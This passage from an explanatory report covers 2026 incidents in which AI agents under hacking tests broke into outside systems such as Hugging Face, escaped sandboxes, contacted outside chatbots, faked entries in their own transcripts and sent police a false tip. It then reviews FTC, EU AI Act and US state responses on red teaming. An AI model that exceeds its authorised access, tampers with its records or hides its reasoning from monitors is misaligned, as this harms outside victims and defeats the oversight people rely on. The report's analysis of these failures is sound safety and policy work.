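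Hugging Face is not a party to LASST's suit. By early December, neither developer appeared to have reached a public settlement with any organization its agents had broken into.

### The federal inquiries

In September, members of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask about the breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. State attorneys general made similar demands. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" an experimental model. OpenAI had not released the model that drove the attack and did not plan to, so a law that applies only to products on the market would not have covered that model.

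The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October, as it confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, so it could act on a misleading promise about safe testing without proving that anyone intended a hack.

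The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, went further in September, suggesting that when an agent hacks someone during a security test, the developer who gave it its instructions should be responsible for the damage, according to The News International. Such a rule would make the developer pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. The argument for this is that the developer chooses to run the test and benefits from it, while the victim can do little to prevent the damage. But the rule could discourage companies from testing for dangerous abilities before release, unless they were equally liable for harm from models they released untested.

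### What the companies changed

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It promised to monitor test transcripts continuously and check outside vendors more strictly, and began arranging a review by METR. It also paused some training, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

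OpenAI shut down ExploitGym, removed the software service from the environment where the agents ran, and locked away the model mainly responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results, on its latest models intended for release. Its new rules for tests include:

- stronger isolation from the internet, so that breaking into one system is not enough to get out;
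- automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests;
- a requirement that staff who receive one of the most severe alerts pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI is also training models to report a broken or impossible task instead of looking for increasingly risky ways to complete it, and to distrust instructions from other agents. On September 16, it published a framework for disclosing such incidents. Reuters noted that companies across the industry had often reported breakouts weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

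### Whether the changes work

Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own tests after the incident. The company says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This result is encouraging but probably too favorable, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the same incident. A fairer test would use an attack that the system's designers had not seen.

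Monitoring also depends on accurate records. METR found that the agents had researched how to change or delete their own transcripts, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained successfully faked entries. All the fakes METR saw were small. The agents discussed such plans openly in their reasoning, so a model that wrote down less of its reasoning would be harder to catch.

OpenAI also measured how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. But OpenAI had left such protections out of its tests to find out what the model could do without them, so putting them back may make the test safer but less informative.

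Clearer instructions are an easier fix. Anthropic thinks that Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if its instructions had identified which systems were part of the exercise. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated tests of Astra support this, since attacks on outside targets almost stopped once the instructions were more explicit. They still occurred in 2 of 500 runs, a rate that would mean about 560 runs in a set as large as the one Anthropic reviewed. The real number should be much lower because the institute designed its test to tempt the model, but a developer that runs so many tests cannot rely on instructions alone.

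Later, in October, Anthropic's models tried to access government websites, and one sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. It is unclear whether Anthropic's new controls applied to that activity.

California alleges that on September 20, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent escaped its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, whereas in the spring it had taken about two weeks to notice the agents' messages. But nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. If the alert was of the most severe kind, that was four times as long as OpenAI's own rule allows.

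METR wants independent researchers to investigate the root causes of such incidents and whether a developer's planned fixes would address them, according to The Decoder. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, much longer than the six days its team had at OpenAI. The evaluators that both companies have promised to embed could do this work if the companies give them the same access to transcripts and models and let them examine the fixes as well as the failure.

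## Europe's legal duty to test the largest models

OpenAI and Anthropic ran their 2026 hacking tests by choice, but European Union law requires developers of the most powerful AI models to attack those models and document what they find. This duty comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce it through its AI Office since August 2, 2026.

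### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market through their reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Because that definition is hard to apply by itself, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Ten thousand chips, each completing 400 trillion operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days.

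Crossing the threshold creates only a presumption, because the amount of computing is a rough guide to danger. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing it, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The duty falls on the model's developer, so the pharmacy in the earlier example would not take it on by building a chatbot on someone else's model.

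*Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers to evaluate their models with standardized, state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and reduce systemic risks. It does not specify how many attacks to run or what score counts as passing, and it refers to standardized protocols although the international standard for AI red teaming is unfinished.

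Article 55 also does not clearly require outside testers. An annex to the Act on documentation mentions "internal and/or external adversarial testing", which suggests a developer may use its own staff. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, nevertheless described testing by external experts as an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her description fits the EU's voluntary code of practice better than it fits the Act.

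### How hard the developer must try

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice came out on July 10, 2025. Developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

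Developers must also consider other risks, and the Code's examples include child sexual abuse material. Unlike UK law, the Code does not let anyone authorize people to test models for this material, so signatories still have to rely on indirect methods.

For each risk, the developer must attack the model at least as skillfully as the people likely to misuse it. If the threat is a criminal group that could retrain the model or connect it to hacking tools, the testers must do the same. They must use methods that reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms in a test. They must also try jailbreaks and similar attacks on the safeguards, to the extent that the developer relies on those safeguards to call the model safe. Some testing must be open-ended, to look for unexpected behavior.

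The Code requires scientific rigor, and its examples of this include large enough samples and repeated runs under different conditions. This would give the Commission grounds to object if a developer tested 520 prompts, found no harmful output, and presented that as proof that a very rare harm would not occur.

Under the Code, test teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are testing for. Members can show this expertise with a doctorate, three years of relevant work or a widely used test method they developed. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, including time to design them and analyze the results. Where appropriate, testers should be able to read the model's reasoning and use the version with the fewest safeguards.

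### When outsiders must take part

Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators and give them the time, information and access they need. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk being tested, experience in testing models and adequate information security. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets they see.

"Independent" means having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaching conclusions free from its control. The definition leaves unclear whether accepting a fee from the developer makes a tester dependent. A testing company that earned most of its income from one developer would probably not qualify, but one with many clients might.

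A developer can do without outsiders in two situations:

- The model is at least as safe as an earlier one that meets the Code's conditions. It must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must have no reason to expect a materially greater risk.
- The developer looked for qualified evaluators early and could not appoint any. A public call open for 20 business days is one way to look. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

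The first exception makes sense for a small update but will rarely apply to a new flagship model, which normally scores higher than its predecessors. The second is easier to abuse, because a developer could offer terms that no careful evaluator would accept and then report that it found nobody. But the developer has to justify the exception to the AI Office, which can ask what terms it offered.

### The promise not to retaliate

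After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission. They also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" for testing or for publishing the findings. The Code doesn't define technical retaliation, but suspending an evaluator's account is the obvious example. The promise holds as long as the evaluators:

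- do not intentionally disrupt the service without permission;
- do not intentionally misuse confidential user data, and collect as little as possible if they come across any;
- do not intentionally use their access for activities that seriously endanger the public;
- do not use their findings to threaten anyone;
- follow the developer's published disclosure procedure.

Under that procedure, the developer may delay publication by at most 30 business days, about six weeks, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would make the danger worse. This limit is better for researchers than the 90 days in the 2024 safe harbor proposal, and much better than a contract that requires the developer's written approval.

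The promise covers only some testers. Samwald and colleagues place it in the rules on monitoring after release, so it is unclear whether testers who see a model before release, as Apollo did with GPT-6 Astra, can rely on it. Developers choose the evaluators using their own criteria, so a doctoral student with an ordinary account is protected only if a developer selects her. The promise probably would not have protected Reid Southen, because copied film images are not among the four risks.

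The Code also gives evaluators no complaints procedure. If a developer closed an evaluator's account in retaliation, the evaluator could tell the AI Office, but the Office would decide whether to act. This is still more than most voluntary safe harbors offer, because a regulator can ask the developer for an explanation.

### Who signed

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers testing. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list.

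A company that does not sign the Code must still comply with *Article 55*, which requires it to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Meta could argue that thorough tests by its own staff are adequate, because the Act leaves room for internal testing. The Commission could answer that outside evaluation has become part of the state of the art. Even for a signatory, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as the Code itself states.

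### What the Commission can do

The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The percentage sets the limit for companies with sales above €500 million, so a company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

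The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Mätzler's date may be more reliable because his firm represents model developers in the EU. In some of the requests, the Office asked about independent external evaluation, which shows that it considers such evaluation important.

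On September 11, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). On November 6, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the agents that had escaped their tests. Virkkunen told ECO that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission did not have the full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

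Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that formal proceedings against both companies could begin before the end of the year or in January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By early December, there appeared to be no public record of a fine or recall under these rules.

### Whether the Act covers a test that escapes

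Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the summer's break-ins, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never planned to release the model that drove the attack on Hugging Face.

The Commission could respond by treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research, Bloomberg's sources suggested. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also explains that a developer can put a model on the market by building it into one of its own systems. An exception for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk. This would help the Commission if employees in Europe used such a model in their daily work, but it is not clear that a hacking test counts as that kind of use.

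The exemption is also weaker for a model the developer was already selling in Europe when the incident occurred. Cornelißen reports that the Commission declined to say which versions were available there.

The Code is clearer because it requires signatories to assess risks throughout development and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Anthropic took six days to publish its three cases, but it may have met the deadline by telling the AI Office sooner. However, a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's reach, and a court would have to decide whether the Commission can fine a company for a failed test of an unreleased model.

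### What four US states require

No US federal law imposes a comparable duty, but four states have passed laws on frontier models. The table compares the parts that affect testing.

| State law | What it requires of large developers | What it does for testers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; describe how far outside evaluators took part; report serious incidents | Protects certain employees who report dangers, but not outside researchers |
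| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents | No safe harbor |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Creates work for auditors, but no safe harbor |
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | Plan for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks | Excludes authorized access from the definition of a cyberattack |

A developer could comply with California's rule on outside evaluators by stating that it used none. Illinois goes further, but its auditors will mainly check whether a developer followed its own safety framework. They could find that a company followed its framework even if the framework required very little red teaming.

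Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access to a computer "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that damages data or a system or makes it unavailable. Under this definition, a security company that attacks a client's network with permission is not carrying out a cyberattack. The wording resembles the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so it may raise the same arguments about whether breaking the terms of use counts as unauthorized access. The definition also seems to leave out intruders who only copy data, which is much of what the agents did at Hugging Face.

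### Testing the claim that no bill has a safe harbor

The comparison of Connecticut with the other states comes from *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) by Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers. The project examined ten bills in seven states, including the four that became law, and found that none contains a safe harbor for good-faith, authorized security research that uses a frontier model.

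California's law supports this claim, since its protections are for employees. But the claim is about people who use an AI model to test another system with the owner's permission. It doesn't directly concern the researchers Longpre and colleagues wanted to protect, who attack the model itself, usually without permission. Michigan's bill, for instance, does not count evaluating a model as deploying it, which Disclose.io reads as protection for a developer that tests its own product.

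The claim also covers only bills on frontier models. Some states do protect certain testers. Texas shields a company from liability if it discovers a violation through red teaming, and Arkansas has an exception for people who test for child sexual abuse imagery. Neither law protects an academic who jailbreaks a chatbot, so her position is about as weak as Disclose.io's findings suggest.

A safe harbor in these bills might not help a researcher much, because none of them creates an offense for researchers or makes them liable. Her main risks come from contracts and federal computer-crime law, and a state cannot waive liability for a federal crime. A state could require large developers to keep researchers' accounts open, but none of the four appears to do so.

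Disclose.io fears that regulation will indirectly lead developers to refuse more security questions, to show regulators they are preventing cyberattacks. It presents this as an inference, and the evidence is thin. The laws based on California's apply to disasters with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and developers were refusing such questions before any of the bills existed. The worry is still plausible, because a company that fears an audit has more reason to refuse a doubtful request than to find out whether the user has permission.

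### Serious testing or paperwork

A legal duty should make red teaming more serious because a developer can no longer drop it when a release is late. Under the Code, the developer must send the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on sale. The report must include the results of relevant tests and at least five randomly chosen samples from each, and the Office can ask for more. Random selection makes it harder for the developer to show only flattering answers.

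Published reports on OpenAI's models suggest that practice has some way to go:

| What the Code asks for | What public reports show |
|---|---|
| Enough time, with at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests | Apollo had GPT-6 Astra for three days; the longest outside access to GPT-5 was at most three weeks |
| Access to the model's reasoning, where appropriate | Apollo could read Astra's reasoning for two of its three days |
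| Access to versions with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate | SecureBio received a helpful-only version of Astra |
| An explanation of whether and how outside results influenced the decision to release | OpenAI's system card for Astra names no change that followed from Apollo's or AISI's work |

OpenAI may have kept its promises despite these gaps. The 20 days are an example rather than a minimum, and they include preparation that an evaluator can do without the model. OpenAI may also have told the AI Office more than it told the public, since the Code requires it to publish only a summary. But the shortage of time limited what Apollo and AISI could learn about Astra.

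Critics who expect the Code to produce paperwork can point out that a developer sets its own limits for acceptable risk, decides whether its model is within them and then explains the decision to the AI Office. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, civil society groups and researchers object that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify test results itself.

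Industry commenters on a draft of the Code had a different complaint. They warned that frequent reports would take safety engineers away from research to write redundant documents. The final version still requires developers to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless a model's abilities and behavior have stayed the same. A large developer can manage this, and records are useful when a test goes wrong. Investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI had kept the transcripts.

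A stricter duty to test may also cause more accidents. To measure a model's full hacking ability, a developer has to remove its safeguards and give it good tools. Agents broke into other companies under these conditions in 2026. The Code mentions sandboxes mainly as a way to stop a model from stealing or copying itself. It has no detailed rules for protecting outsiders during a test, so the Commission would have to derive them from the general duty to assess the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control.

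The public record does not yet fully support the argument that the duty will produce serious testing. The AI Office has asked the right questions about outside evaluators, but it has not published the answers or announced an evaluation of its own. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler. If the AI Office repeats even a few of a developer's tests and compares the results, developers will have a reason to report failures accurately that they don't have when they only submit a written report.
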